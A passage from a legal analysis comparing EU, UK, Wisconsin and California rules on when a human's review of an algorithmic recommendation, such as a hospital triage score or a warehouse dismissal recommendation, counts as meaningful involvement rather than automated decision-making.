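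The exception for preparation is more troubling, because describing a case is already a step of moral deliberation. A program might summarise the notes on the man on the ventilator and leave out his daughter's report of his wishes. Its maker could call this preparation, yet the summary may change what the team decides. The recital offers some protection because it describes a program without material influence as one that has no impact on the "substance" of a decision. But a maker who thinks of summaries as clerical work may not notice that they can have such an impact.

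No exception applies if a program on the list profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Act adopts, includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health, so the triage program is high-risk even if every doctor ignores it. Regulators therefore don't have to measure its influence, but they also can't tell from the classification whether a particular doctor is using the score as advice.

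Article 14 of the Act deals more directly with doctors. Makers of high-risk programs must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a program provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Lawmakers therefore did not assume that calling a program advisory made it safe. But overseers who are aware of the bias may still show it, and the article doesn't mention moral deference.

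None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Following the July 2026 amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need outside safety assessment under other EU laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 6*).

### Britain: meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. According to Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, the data protection regulator published draft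 guidance on 31 March 2026.

Under the same section of the Act, a decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it. The triage doctor has that opportunity with every patient, even if she confirms a hundred scores without reading them. Since Parliament instead required "meaningful" involvement for everyone else, an opportunity she doesn't use presumably isn't enough.

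Failing the test has milder consequences than it used to. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the law went from banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data. The hospital could let the program decide alone only if the patient explicitly consented, or if a contract or the law provided a basis and there was also a substantial public interest. The woman with stomach pain probably hasn't consented to that, so it matters a lot whether the doctor's confirmation counts as meaningful.

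### California: replacing a person or assisting one

The California Privacy Protection Agency first planned to regulate advice as well as decisions. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* applied to technology that would execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. The draft would have covered a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a decision. But Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, and the final rules are narrower.

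California's rules on automated decision-making cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that this means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that, to count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, as the California Privacy Protection Agency records, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

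This definition requires the reviewer to have and use both knowledge and authority, two of the conditions for being really free to depart from advice. A strict regulator could conclude that a twenty-second review doesn't count, because nobody can analyse everything relevant in that time.

A newer Californian law applies even when an automated system does not completely replace the human decision-maker. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" (chapter 859 of the 2026 statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The Act does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes. It is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which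 would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

Suppose a warehouse's program recommends dismissing a packer because her output has fallen by a fifth. Her manager can check the recommendation against the data behind it, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If he can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, he isn't allowed to use it. If he dismisses her, he must tell her in writing that the company relied primarily on the program and that a person corroborated its output.

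Corroborating, though, means starting from the machine's conclusion and looking for support. The manager can confirm that the packer's output fell by a fifth without asking whether it is fair to dismiss someone whose father is dying. He could call the machine's output incomplete because it leaves out her father, but the law doesn't clearly require him to look for such facts. A duty to give the best case against dismissal would make him think harder about dismissing her.

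Another California bill, AB 1979, draws the same distinction in healthcare. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that the bill bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, but still allows AI to advise.

### The triage score under each test

Some of these rules could not apply directly to the woman's case. *Loomis* concerns criminal sentencing, SB 947 concerns employees, and California's privacy law exempts most medical records. The table therefore applies their tests by analogy.

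| Test | Result for the triage score | What the test can miss about moral deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*: is the score determinative? | Probably, unless the doctor can give other reasons that independently support the wait | Whether those reasons moved her or she found them afterwards |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA: does the user draw strongly on the score? | Probably an automated decision by the company, if a five-hour wait affects the patient significantly enough | Whether the doctor weighed the case and simply agreed |
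| AI Act: is it a listed use, and does it profile people? | High-risk, whatever the doctor does | How anyone uses a particular score |
| UK: is there meaningful human involvement? | Depends on what she does before confirming; a glance is probably not enough | Which parts of the deliberation her involvement has to include |
| California privacy rules: does a qualified person analyse the output? | Outside the rules if she really analyses it with the patient's notes | Whether she considers anything beyond the medical facts |
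| SB 947: does the user rely on it solely or primarily? | Forbidden if she only signs; otherwise someone must corroborate it | Whether a better option exists than the one recommended |

Now suppose that the doctor examines every patient before looking at the score and still agrees with it 98% of the time. The program should now count as advisory under the British and Californian privacy tests. Its status under the AI Act doesn't change. The SCHUFA test is harder to apply, because high agreement alone doesn't show that she draws strongly on the score, and only a record of her first judgements could prove that she doesn't. The test is easier to apply to credit, because a bank employee often knows little about an applicant beyond the score and a few figures.

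Even this careful doctor may not consider the moral question. The score estimates urgency, and the hospital decided that urgency alone should determine who waits. The hospital could have given some priority to severe pain, or to a frightened patient of 85 who came in by himself. If the doctor corrects a mistyped blood pressure and raises the woman's score from 41 to 55, she has used her knowledge and authority, and a regulator would probably call her involvement meaningful. But she has not asked whether five hours of pain should count for something when the condition isn't dangerous.

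Wisconsin's sentencing law comes nearest to requiring that kind of thinking. Besides limiting the use of COMPAS, it requires judges to address the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public, and to explain how these led to the sentence. A judge can still invent the explanation, but it has to mention considerations that no risk score includes, and the offender can appeal if it doesn't. The British and European data protection rules let the woman in the waiting room challenge an automated decision, but they don't require the doctor to write down why she should wait.
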